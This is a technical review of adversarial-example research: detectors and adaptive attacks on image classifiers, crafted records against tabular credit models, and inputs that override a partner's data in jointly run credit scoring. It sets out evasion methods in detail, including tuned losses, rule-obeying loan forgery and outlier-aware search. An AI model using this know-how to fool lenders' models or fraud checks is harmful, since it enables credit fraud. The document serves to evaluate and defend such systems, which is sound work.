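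Lee and colleagues tried four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth attack is Carlini and Wagner's. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent for a ResNet, a common type of deep network, trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives results for local intrinsic dimensionality, a competing detector that uses distances to neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data around an image fill.

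| Attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM only | Local intrinsic dimensionality, tuned on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.3 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 88.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 82.2 |

The detector performed fairly well on attacks it had not been tuned on. A combination of kernel density and the network's own confidence did far worse. After tuning on FGSM, its ROC-AUC on BIM was 16%, so it usually ranked the crafted image as *less* suspicious than the honest one. The paper's introduction presents the 95.8% as the share of attacks caught while accepting 95% of honest images, but the results table lists it as ROC-AUC. Carlini and Wagner had asked for a different measure, the detection rate at 1% false alarms. More importantly, none of the four attacks tries to evade the detector.

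### How to test against an informed attacker

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker gets another turn. The paper also advises judging a defence by the best attack on each image. If one attack fools the system on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each has a 50% success rate when reported separately, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

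Adaptive attacks are easy to run badly. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the crafted images. Had they stopped there, the defence would have seemed fairly robust. They traced the failure to a loss that varied too much in size for gradient descent to work. They then rewrote the loss to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and the success rate rose to 98%.

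Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this kind of mistake throughout the literature. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they got around all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of these defences. The new attacks used only existing techniques and were simpler than the designers' own.

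One of the thirteen was a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for an honest image. Its designers claimed to catch 71% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce two kinds of abnormal image. Some lie so close to a decision boundary that noise tips them back over it, and others have far more confident predictions than honest images do. They therefore chose an honest image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that made the crafted image's logits match:

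$$\min_{x'}\;\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the adversarial images. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the test caught none, though it rejected some clean images.

In a second case, the result depended on the attack's loss function. The defence trained one detector for each class and consulted only the detector for the class the network predicted. The designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the perturbation it was allowed. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, attacked only its detector and kept the best result for each image. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of images on which the system withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search from ten random points lowered the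 figure by only one more percentage point, which makes it less likely that a weak search explains the result.

Their main requirements for a fair test are a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success, as few separate terms as possible, and an attack designed for the particular defence. They warn against reusing their attacks as templates, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

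An attacker could also target the Mahalanobis detector by matching the features of an honest image. If $\phi(x')=\phi(x_t)$ at some layer, the two images have the same distance there, so a detector using only that layer can't reject the crafted image without rejecting the honest one. Lee and colleagues use several layers, which makes matching harder because early layers retain more detail of the original picture. But an informed attacker could also add the weighted sum of distances to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with the density.

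*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests a Mahalanobis detector on network features against an attack that reverses the usual aim. The attack changes a picture so much that people can no longer recognise it, while the network still labels it correctly. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector flagged 100% of these images, whereas tests based on the network's confidence flagged none. An attacker who adapted to the detector evaded it with no loss of success. Large changes give the attacker more options than small ones, so the experiment doesn't show how Lee and colleagues' full detector would fare against an informed attacker limited to small changes.

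### Why strong detection would imply strong classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting crafted images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier. A detector is robust on an honest image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

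The classifier receives an image $\hat x$, which an attacker may have moved up to $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the label of $\hat x$. Otherwise it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always finds a point, because the detector accepts $x$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any point it finds has the right label, because that point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector accepts no point with a wrong label.

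Suppose a record has a single column, its honest value is 10, and the detector is robust at distance 4. For any value between 6 and 14, the detector either gives the right label or rejects. If the attacker submits 12 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 10 to 14 for a value the detector accepts. It will find at least the value 10, and every accepted value in that range has the right label.

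Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. The detector always rejects a crafted image that has a wrong label and lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an honest image, because the point halfway between them still has the right label. However, it also rejects honest images near a decision boundary.

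Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. He subtracts a detector's false-alarm rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error from 100% to get a cautious estimate of the robustness claimed. He compares this with the robustness of the best known classifier at half the distance. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results imply robustness of at least 81% for changes of up to 20 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value, while the best known classifier reached 59% at 10 steps. The results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

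Most of those papers had tested only fixed attacks, but adaptive tests could also give implausible results. One detector missed at most 19% of its designers' adaptive attacks at a 20% false alarm rate, with a 5% error rate on ordinary inputs. Those figures imply that a classifier could reach 56% robustness at half the attack distance, where the best existing classifier reaches 10%. Tramèr concludes that a stronger attack would probably break the detector.

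None of this proves that robust detection is impossible. The constructed classifier has to search a huge space of images, which is intractable for a neural network, so a good detector could exist without yielding a usable classifier. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests that robust classification is possible too. Tramèr argues for scepticism on empirical grounds, because researchers have not found a way to turn extra computation into robustness and the construction needs no extra training data. The theorem also requires a proper distance between inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker who pastes a conspicuous patch onto a picture, and for tables that mix numbers with categories it depends on choosing a sensible distance.

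The equivalence also suggests how much a detector can add. On CIFAR-10, one classifier is mathematically guaranteed to label 39% of images correctly when each pixel value changes by up to 4 steps. A detector's guarantee holds for 37% of images at up to 8 steps. With current methods, letting a classifier reject inputs roughly doubles the change that an attacker needs.

Whether a larger change stops the attacker depends on whether a person or another check would notice it, and in an automated system no person may see the input. The density test on MNIST forced changes that a person might notice, but on CIFAR-10 the images still looked normal even after dropout increased the required change fivefold.

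### Distance-based detection in 2026

The 2017 and 2018 experiments used small images and networks that are now old, but the Mahalanobis detector remains a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) both compare their methods with it. The second paper applies the four attacks from Lee and colleagues' paper to CIFAR images and adds a newer attack, Diff-PGD, for larger images. According to *AEGIS* (2026), both Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality often become less effective on deeper networks and complex data.

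*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis detector on medical scans. The detector did well against typical attacks but was less accurate than the paper's own method and raised more false alarms. The paper calls the detector vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the features it measures. The proposed method adds random noise to an image and observes how the prediction changes, and the paper argues that an attacker would struggle to make an image that withstands noise. Tramèr and colleagues made such images in 2020 against a test built on a similar idea, so the argument needs support from a test against an adaptive attack.

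*USAD* (2026) does include one for its batch test. The attacker knows both the classifier and the detector, and maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)-\text{STAT}$$

where STAT is the detector's statistic for the whole batch and each change $\delta_i$ stays within a fixed limit. The formula adds up $N$ losses and subtracts a single statistic, with no weight to balance the two. If the losses are much larger, the search will mostly fool the classifier and make little effort to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same weakness in one of the thirteen evaluations they examined, where the designers had combined four loss terms without tuning their weights.

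## Crafted rows in tables of loans, incomes and other mixed data

Every pixel in an image is a number on the same scale, and an attacker can change any of them slightly without spoiling the picture. A loan application mixes amounts, dates and categories such as the purpose of the loan, and a category can't be changed slightly. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes further limits on a crafted record. Some columns, such as a date of birth, should stay fixed. Others have a sensible range, which rules out an age of 200. Columns also depend on one another, so a person's age has to match their age group.

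The models are still easy to fool. The study tried five attacks, most of them designed for images. One of its datasets, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants in 20 columns, 15 of them categorical. DeepFool made a logistic regression give the wrong answer in 81% of cases. The model was right about 80.5% of applicants before the attack, so DeepFool probably reversed almost every prediction and turned the model's original mistakes into correct answers.

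### Outlier rates on eleven tables

*TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, measured how often crafted records become outliers. The study used eleven datasets, including census records (Adult), court records (COMPAS) and electricity data, but none contained loans. The models were a logistic regression and three neural networks. The study ran FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of BIM that starts from a random point near the original record. A crafted record counted as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeded a chi-squared threshold. The ranges below cover the four models.

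| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |
| jm1 (21 numerical columns) | 100% | 52–83% | 16–78% |

FGSM, BIM and PGD usually fooled the models, but they change almost every numerical column without accounting for how the columns vary together. DeepFool makes smaller changes, and He and colleagues rank it best at combining a high success rate with inconspicuous records. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced fewer outliers on the mixed tables, partly because it often barely changed the record and failed to fool the model. On breast cancer data, even with these two attacks, 67 to 93% of the crafted records were outliers.

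The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the outlier rate and three other measures. Lower is better on all four, and the lowest value dominates a harmonic mean, so one very low value can produce a good score even when the outlier rate is 100%. The separate outlier rates are more informative than the ranking.

The paper gives FGSM, BIM and PGD a budget of 0.3, which lets every column move by 30% of its range. On a table with five columns, this allows a distance of at most $0.3\sqrt5\approx0.67$, yet the paper reports an average distance of 1.27 for PGD against logistic regression. The attacks probably used the budgets in the paper's appendix, which range from 0.07 to 1 depending on the dataset and model. Many outlier tests would detect changes as large as the reported average.

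The paper also gives no false-alarm rate. Its printed formula measures the distance from a crafted record to its own original, so an unaltered record would always score zero. The results suggest that the experiments instead used the ordinary distance from the centre of the data, because the outlier rate on jm1 was still at least 16% when Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logistic regression changed practically no columns. If so, the test rejects roughly one in six unaltered jm1 records, or more.

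### Why one Mahalanobis distance suits these tables badly

The chi-squared threshold assumes that each column is normally distributed, but incomes are skewed. Suppose the median monthly income is 3,000 and the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. Income then has a mean of about 3,830 and a standard deviation of about 3,050. A test on this column alone, set for 1% false alarms, accepts everything within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean. It rejects the 2.6% of honest applicants who earn more than about 11,700 but never rejects a low income, because even zero is only 1.26 standard deviations below the mean. Taking logarithms before the test would make this column normally distributed.

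Categories are harder to fix. He and colleagues give each possible value its own column, which contains 1 if the record has that value and 0 otherwise. The columns for one category always add up to 1, so the operator has to drop one of them before inverting the covariance matrix. If a share $p$ of applicants has a given value, and the category is unrelated to the other columns, every applicant with that value gets

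$$\frac1p-1$$

added to the squared distance. For a loan purpose that 1% of applicants state, this is 99. With ten columns after encoding, the 99% threshold is 23.2, so the test rejects every one of these applicants. An attacker who switches to a purpose that 60% of applicants state adds only 0.67.

The attacks handle categories poorly. On Adult and COMPAS, all the attacks on neural networks except PGD left the category columns almost unchanged. PGD altered about half of the encoded columns, which He and colleagues attribute to the way it projects records back into the permitted region. Its random start alone may explain this. Most encoded columns contain 0, and if the software keeps values between 0 and 1, about half of the random shifts raise the value and the rest have no effect. A record with 0.2 in the self-employed column matches no real application, and a check for whole numbers would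 reject it.

### Attacks by query and attacks by transfer

An isolation forest doesn't assume that the values in each column follow a bell curve. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) used one in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* to compare two kinds of attack by people who cannot see inside the model. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits a record repeatedly and adjusts it after each answer. The two versions they tried, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, start from a record that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original. In a transferred attack, the attacker trains a substitute neural network on similar data, crafts the record against the substitute and submits it to the real model once.

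Itzhakev and colleagues used data on intensive-care patients, video transmissions, and Twitter users whom annotators had marked as hateful or not. All the target models were ensembles of decision trees. The researchers trained a separate outlier test on the honest records of each class and sent each crafted record to the test for the class that the model had predicted. This helps because a record altered to look like another class may still be ordinary for its original class. They kept false alarms below 5%.

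The detection rates cover only records that had fooled the model, so the attack success rate with the test in place is the original success rate multiplied by the share of those records that pass the test. The table shows this calculation for a gradient boosting model. Some of the detection rates are ranges across several models, so the last column is approximate. The transferred attack in the table changes the data columns that matter most to a random forest.

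| Data and attack | Fools the model | Isolation forest catches | Fools the model and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, boundary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Twitter, HopSkipJump | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Twitter, transferred | 86% | up to 20% | at least 69% |
| Intensive care, boundary | 99% | 95–97% | 3–5% |
| Intensive care, HopSkipJump | 98% | 20–30% | 69–78% |
| Intensive care, transferred | 41% | under 30% | over 28% |

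An outlier test cuts the boundary attack's success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. On the Twitter data, the query-based attacks changed about 103 of the 115 columns and the transferred attacks about 7, which helps explain why the transferred records were harder to catch. HopSkipJump did well on the patient data but needed around 120,000 queries per record, which a lender could notice by counting queries. On the video data, the forest caught at most about a quarter of the query-based records and almost none of the transferred ones. Its false-alarm rate was 0.07% for one class and 1.45% for the other, so it had less chance of catching anything.

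### Checking the model's explanation

Itzhakev and colleagues also tested how the model arrived at its answer, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each column. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest contribution of each column among honest training records. They flagged a crafted record if any of its contributions fell outside that column's range.

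The two kinds of test caught different records. On the video data, the explanation check flagged 90% of the records from one transferred attack on gradient boosting, while the isolation forest missed nearly all of them. On the Twitter data, the isolation forest caught all the boundary records aimed at XGBoost, another tree ensemble, but the explanation check flagged only 26% of them.

The study reports no false-alarm rate for the explanation check, and it could be high. If $n$ honest records set the range for a column, a new honest record falls outside it with a probability of about $2/(n+1)$. The Twitter training data contained about 400 different hateful users, so this probability is about 0.5% per column. If the 115 columns varied independently, the check could reject up to about 43% of honest records in the hateful class.

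### A monthly payment that does not fit the loan

A lender can also check rules that honest records always obey. Suppose an applicant asks for 12,000 at 12% a year over 36 months. For a loan of $P$ with $n$ equal monthly payments at a monthly rate $r$, the payment is

$$m=\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

which gives 398.57. An attacker who has learned that the model favours low payments changes this column to 320.

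| Version | Amount | Yearly rate | Term | Monthly payment | Columns plausible | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12,000 | 12% | 36 months | 398.57 | Yes | Yes |
| Payment changed alone | 12,000 | 12% | 36 months | 320.00 | Yes | No |
| Repaired | 12,000 | 12% | 60 months | 266.93 | Yes | Yes |

The altered record passes every check on a single column. It may also pass a Mahalanobis test, because the test treats the relation between columns as a straight line with some scatter, and the payment formula is curved. If the straight-line prediction for this loan is 415 and unaltered payments have a standard deviation of 45 around their predictions, a payment of 320 is only 2.1 standard deviations too low. A program that recalculates the payment finds the mismatch.

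A constraint-aware attack repairs the record by changing the term to 60 months and calculating the payment from the formula. This lowers the payment further and breaks no rules. The record now describes a loan that the applicant could take out, so the lender depends on the model to judge it correctly.

An attacker who doesn't know the lender's formula can estimate it. Itzhakev and colleagues train a regression on honest records to predict each dependent column from the others, and update that column whenever the attack changes another one. They used this method for four columns of the patient data, including parts of a clinical score whose inputs are partly missing from the table. The method doesn't handle columns that depend on each other in a circle. An estimated payment could pass an outlier test but would rarely match an exact formula to the cent.

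### Attacks that obey the rules

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if the crafted record obeys every rule. One of its five datasets contains 1.2 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. The attacker cannot change 19 columns that the lender controls, and the paper's appendix lists ten rules between columns, seven of them non-linear. In another dataset, which describes web addresses, the host name can't be longer than the whole address.

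The attack combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm. The gradient search penalises broken rules and moves records back towards valid values. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate records, recombines them and selects for fooling the model, staying close to the original and breaking as few rules as possible. It needs no gradient, so it can handle rules such as "if this count is above zero, that one must be too".

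For the loan data, the attacks start from loans that the lender should turn down. The table gives the percentage that each neural network classified correctly before and after the attack. Adversarial training means training on crafted records with their correct labels.

| Model | Normal training, before → after | Adversarial training, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9 | 73.9 → 70.3 |
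| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0 | 69.5 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4 | 65.5 → 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 → 53.6 | 15.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

With normal training, the five models performed almost equally well before the attack, but only STG was robust to it. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust but made STG and TabNet perform very poorly even on unaltered loans. Among normally trained models, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

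### Adding the outlier score to the search

Simonetto et al. tested adversarial training and synthetic training data as defences, so their attack never had to pass an outlier test. Itzhakev et al. and He et al. applied outlier tests, but only to finished records. The transferred attacks try to keep the substitute network's internal representation close to the original's, but none of the attacks accounts for the outlier score, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the tests would catch an informed attacker. He et al. mention an exception from 2021, in which Cartella et al. adapted query-based attacks to get past anomaly detection in fraud systems.

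An informed attacker could use the same genetic algorithm and add the isolation forest's score as a fourth aim, since the algorithm already balances three aims and needs only a score for each. For the loan, the attacker could try many amounts and terms, calculate the payment for each combination, and submit the most ordinary-looking one that the model approves.

How often such a combination exists probably depends on how many columns the attacker can change. In the video data, attackers could alter only 9 of the 23 columns, and the query-based attacks succeeded in 50 to 83% of attempts, even with no limit on queries. In the other two datasets, attackers could alter 45 of 74 and 109 of 115 columns, and the attacks succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts. The video models were also the most accurate, which may explain part of the difference.

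## Credit scoring split between two companies, and inputs that override the other party

A payments company that scores loan applicants jointly with a bank can falsify only its own columns, and the prediction also depends on the bank's columns. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) showed that the company can still often choose values for its own columns that fix the joint prediction almost regardless of the bank's data. The paper calls such values an adversarial dominating input.

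In the main example, a financial technology firm and a bank send their embeddings to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the prediction to both companies. All three train the model honestly, and the attack begins only once the finished model is in use.

To check whether the company's values $x_A$ dominate, Pang and colleagues pair them with each of $n$ test records $x_B^i$ from the bank. They then count how often the joint prediction $F$ is the attacker's target label $t$:

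$$r(x_A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_A,x_B^i)=t\big]$$

The input dominates at the 95% threshold if $r\ge0.95$, so with 1,000 bank records, at least 950 of the combinations must produce the label the attacker wants. The study also uses a stricter 99% threshold.

An ordinary adversarial record only has to fool the model when combined with one applicant's bank data, and it usually fails with anyone else's. Pang and colleagues used FGSM to make such records for Vehicle, a dataset of vehicle shapes, and only 2.8% of them dominated at the 95% threshold.

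### What the company gains

Most obviously, a dishonest company could make the model return a good credit score for customers with poor bank records, without needing to know what those records contain.

The company could also earn more. Some joint systems pay each party for each prediction according to how much its data contributed. Pang and colleagues estimated the contributions by measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes in each party's values. On Credit, a dataset of 30,000 bank customers, the attacker's share was 46% with normal inputs and 86% with dominating ones. On Vehicle, it rose from 50% to 78%.

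These shares are estimates, because the software frameworks in the study do not calculate rewards. The attack also minimises the measure of the bank's influence that the estimate uses. A system that pays by a different formula might be harder to exploit.

### Why a dominating input can look ordinary

The simplest model in the study is a logistic regression split between the two parties. The company contributes a weighted sum of its columns, $u=\theta_A^{\top}x_A$, and the bank contributes $v=\theta_B^{\top}x_B$. The predicted probability of repayment is

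$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}}$$

If $u$ is large enough, no realistic value of $v$ can change the decision. Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs always exist in such a model when the company can submit any value and its columns have some weight. They prove the same for a simple neural network split between the parties.

A contribution doesn't have to be extreme to override the other party's. Suppose the model approves applicants when $u+v>0$, and both contributions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A contribution of $u=1.64$ then wins approval when paired with 95% of bank records, and $u=2.33$ does so with 99%. About 5% of honest applicants have a $u$ above 1.64 and another 5% have a $u$ below −1.64, so about one honest record in ten dominates the decision, toward either approval or rejection.

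A change of this size becomes even less visible when the company spreads it over many columns. If the company has 13 independent, standardised columns with equal weights, it can raise $u$ from 0 to 1.64 by raising each column by only 0.46 standard deviations. This adds 2.7 to the record's squared Mahalanobis distance. Honest records have an average squared distance of 13, and the 99% threshold is 27.7, so nearly all altered records would pass.

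### Searching for a dominating input

The attack starts from one of the company's real records $x_A$ and builds up a total change $V$ by working through a small set of bank records. For each bank record $x_B$, it looks for the next step $\delta$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,S(x_A+V+\delta,\;x_B)+\beta\,\ell(x_A+V+\delta,\;x_B;\;t)$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model predicts the target label. $S$ measures how much a small change in the bank's values would affect the output, so minimising it reduces the bank's influence. The attack adds each step to $V$, with some momentum from the previous step, and continues until the input dominates or it reaches the round limit.

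Pang and colleagues call this unbounded version random mutation, although the search isn't random. The bounded version penalizes the size of each step and limits the total change in each column to that column's variance among the company's normal records. This keeps the crafted values close to ordinary ones, so they're likely to pass checks on a single column's range, mean or variance.

Variance is measured in squared units, so the strictness of this limit depends on how the columns are scaled. If a column has a standard deviation of 1, its variance is also 1, and the attack may move it by a full standard deviation. Across the 13 equal columns above, this could raise $u$ by 3.6, which is enough to make almost any record dominate. If the columns are scaled to a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04, so the attack may move each column by only a fifth of a standard deviation and raise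 $u$ by at most 0.72.

The limit also applies to the change, not the final value, so a column that starts 2.5 standard deviations above its mean could end up 3.5 above it and fail a three-standard-deviation check. The limit does not preserve the correlations between columns either.

In the white-box version, the attacking company can calculate gradients through the bank's part of the model. In the black-box version, it estimates them with the help of a few bank customers, who tell it what is in their bank records. Some of them also register slightly altered data with the bank. The coordinator announces whose record comes next, so the company knows when one of its helpers is being scored and can test a new version of its input. It compares the outputs for the original and altered bank records to estimate how much influence the bank's values still have.

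Pang and colleagues used 20 bank records in most experiments, which is enough because a change that overrides one bank record tends to override others too. On MNIST, with each image split into a left and a right half, changes built from five basic directions overrode more than 80% of the other party's inputs. In the logistic regression, only one direction matters, because the company affects the prediction only through $u$.

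In *VTarbel*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has another party's test records and can see the model's output scores. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bank might discover the helpers if it investigated its customers' data closely. Repeated scoring requests for the same 20 people could also reveal the attack.

The attack can work without the helpers' records if the company knows the range of each of the bank's columns. Pang and colleagues replaced the 20 bank records with random values from those ranges. The success rate of the black-box bounded attack fell from 87.1% to 57.2% on Vehicle, but stayed at 54% on Credit.

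### How often the search succeeds

The table gives the percentage of inputs that dominate. The first two result columns show unaltered records and random values drawn from the company's normal ranges, both at the 95% threshold. The remaining columns show the black-box attack. In NUS-WIDE, one party holds pictures and the other holds their text tags.

| Dataset | Unaltered, 95% | Random values, 95% | Unbounded attack, 95% | Bounded attack, 95% | Bounded attack, 99% |
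|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25.0 | 52.7 | 99.0 | 54.1 | 41.1 |
| Vehicle | 0.9 | 10.5 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 60.0 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 43.8 |

At the 95% threshold, the bounded attack on Credit does only slightly better than random values. A quarter of the unaltered records already dominate, and the 54.1% may include some of these. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the task's two labels and small number of records. The imbalance between the labels probably matters too. They report that only 5,000 of the 30,000 customers belong to the bad class, so a model that usually predicts "good" will give the same answer for most combinations.

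The stricter 99% threshold gives clearer evidence on Credit, because only 2.1% of unaltered records dominate at that level, compared with 41.1% after the attack. An attacker who sees the bank's gradients succeeds more often, with 87.6% of records dominating at the 95% threshold and 52.6% at 99%. The study doesn't report separate success rates for the two labels, so turning a bad credit score into a good one may be much easier or much harder than the reverse.

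On the Vehicle dataset, hardly any unaltered records dominate, so most of the 87.1% comes from the attack. The dataset has only 946 records, covering four types of vehicle, with nine columns for each party. The result shows that the method works on small numerical tables, but the dataset isn't financial.

The attack's success also depends on how the columns are divided. When one party held 19 of the 28 vertical strips of each MNIST image, 72% of its unaltered inputs dominated, compared with under 1% when the parties held 14 each. Adding parties reduces the attacker's share. With the white-box bounded attack on MNIST, the success rate at the 95% threshold fell from 34.5% with two parties to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On CIFAR-10 it was still 49% with five. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend giving each party a similar number of columns, though a lender can't always choose which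 data its partner has.

### Two detection tests with different results

Pang and colleagues first trained a classifier to distinguish inputs from the bounded attack from normal ones, using equal numbers of each. Its ROC-AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. An outlier test doesn't have the labelled attack examples that this classifier learned from, so the result suggests that an outlier test on the raw columns would also do badly.

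It's weak evidence, though, because the paper doesn't name the dataset or the type of classifier. In the logistic regression above, a classifier that learned the model's weights could detect the attack quite well, because every input crafted for approval has an unusually high $u$. But if the examples included attacks towards both labels, a linear classifier could miss the pattern, because half of the inputs would have a high $u$ and half a low one.

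The second test used the embeddings that the attacker sends to the coordinator. Pang and colleagues collected these for equal numbers of dominating and normal inputs. They then grouped them into five clusters with K-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They labeled each cluster "attack" or "normal" according to which kind of input was more common in it.

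Accuracy averaged over ten runs was between 60% and 85% at the 95% threshold, with 72% on Credit and 85% on Vehicle. At the 99% threshold, it was between 57% and 89%. Inputs that dominate at 99% generally need larger changes, which makes them easier to separate from normal inputs.

The two results are consistent because the tests measure different things. The company's part of the model combines its columns according to their effect on the prediction. In the example with 13 columns, each column moves by 0.46 standard deviations, but the output moves by 1.64. Small changes across many columns can therefore be easier to detect in the embedding than in the raw data. Tan and colleagues report that embeddings from earlier attacks on vertical systems often lie far from honest ones, so detectors such as a kernel density estimate find them easily.

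The inputs may have differed as well. The 0.54 result is for the bounded attack. The clustering test used inputs from the white-box attack, but the paper doesn't specify whether they were bounded. If they were unbounded, the clustering result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect the stealthier, bounded attack.

### What the clustering accuracy would mean for a lender

In a balanced set, labeling each cluster by its majority guarantees at least 50% accuracy, even if the clusters have nothing to do with the attack. The 60% on CIFAR-10 is therefore only ten percentage points above the minimum. Pang and colleagues also don't describe separate test data, so they may have used the same examples to label the clusters and to measure accuracy.

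The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and one can't be calculated from the published averages. On Vehicle, 85% accuracy on a balanced set would mean an F1 of at least 0.82, which is the value if every error is a missed attack. The reported F1 is 0.79, so either the results varied considerably between the ten runs or the sets weren't exactly balanced.

The missing rate matters a lot to a lender. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 applications are crafted, and that the test is 72% accurate on a balanced set, as it was on Credit. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the test catches 72 crafted applications but also rejects about 27,600 honest ones, so only 0.3% of the rejected applications are crafted.

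If all the errors are misses, the test catches about 45 crafted applications and rejects no honest ones. But each experiment used only a few hundred inputs, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is close to zero. Even if none of 200 honest inputs fell into an attack cluster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the lender would reject about 1,500 honest applicants along with the 45 crafted applications.

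A lender couldn't run the clustering on its incoming applications alone either. If one application in a thousand were crafted, attacks would almost never form the majority of a cluster, so the method would mark every cluster as normal. The lender would have to create its own attack examples first and hope a real attacker's inputs resembled them.

The lender would also need to see its partner's embeddings, but in the systems that Pang and colleagues studied, the parties encrypt what they exchange. The researchers therefore consider the test difficult to deploy, especially in systems without a trusted coordinator.

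### Comparing the company's data with the bank's

Neither test checked whether the company's values fit the bank's values for the same applicant. A dominating input has to work with most bank records, so it will often be paired with data it doesn't match. Suppose the company reports spending 1.65 standard deviations above average for every applicant. If spending and income have a correlation of 0.9, a joint Mahalanobis test with a 1% false-alarm rate rejects about 65% of these applications. The accepted applicants all have above-average incomes, but the attacker mainly wants to help people with poor bank records. With a correlation of 0.3, the same test accepts 97% of the applications, including most of those from people with low incomes.

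On MNIST, Pang and colleagues found cases in which a crafted left half and a normal right half formed a recognisable digit, but the model gave a different answer. They expect plausible combinations to be easier to produce on Credit, because nobody can judge a row of numbers by eye. A statistical test might still detect a mismatch, but they did not run one.

### Measuring the bank's influence

A label holder could also test for domination directly by combining the company's embedding with many stored bank records and rejecting the application if the prediction almost never changed. This check measures the input's effect on the model, so it doesn't depend on the values looking unusual. Pang and colleagues mention the related idea of measuring the bank's influence on a prediction to recognise normal inputs that dominate only by chance.

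Judging by their figures for unaltered records, this check would reject 0.9% of honest applicants on Vehicle at the 95% threshold but 25% on Credit, a rate no lender could accept. At the 99% threshold, it would reject 0.1% and 2.1%. An attacker who knew the threshold could stop the search just below it. The attack would then fail for slightly more applicants, but every crafted input would pass the check.

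*ADI* also describes how honest parties can look for dominating inputs before an attacker does. The method, fuzz testing, makes many random changes to an input and keeps those that bring it closer to dominating. The parties share only a single number describing their influence on each prediction. At the 95% threshold, two hours of testing turned 235 of 500 starting inputs on Credit and 392 of 500 on Vehicle into dominating ones.

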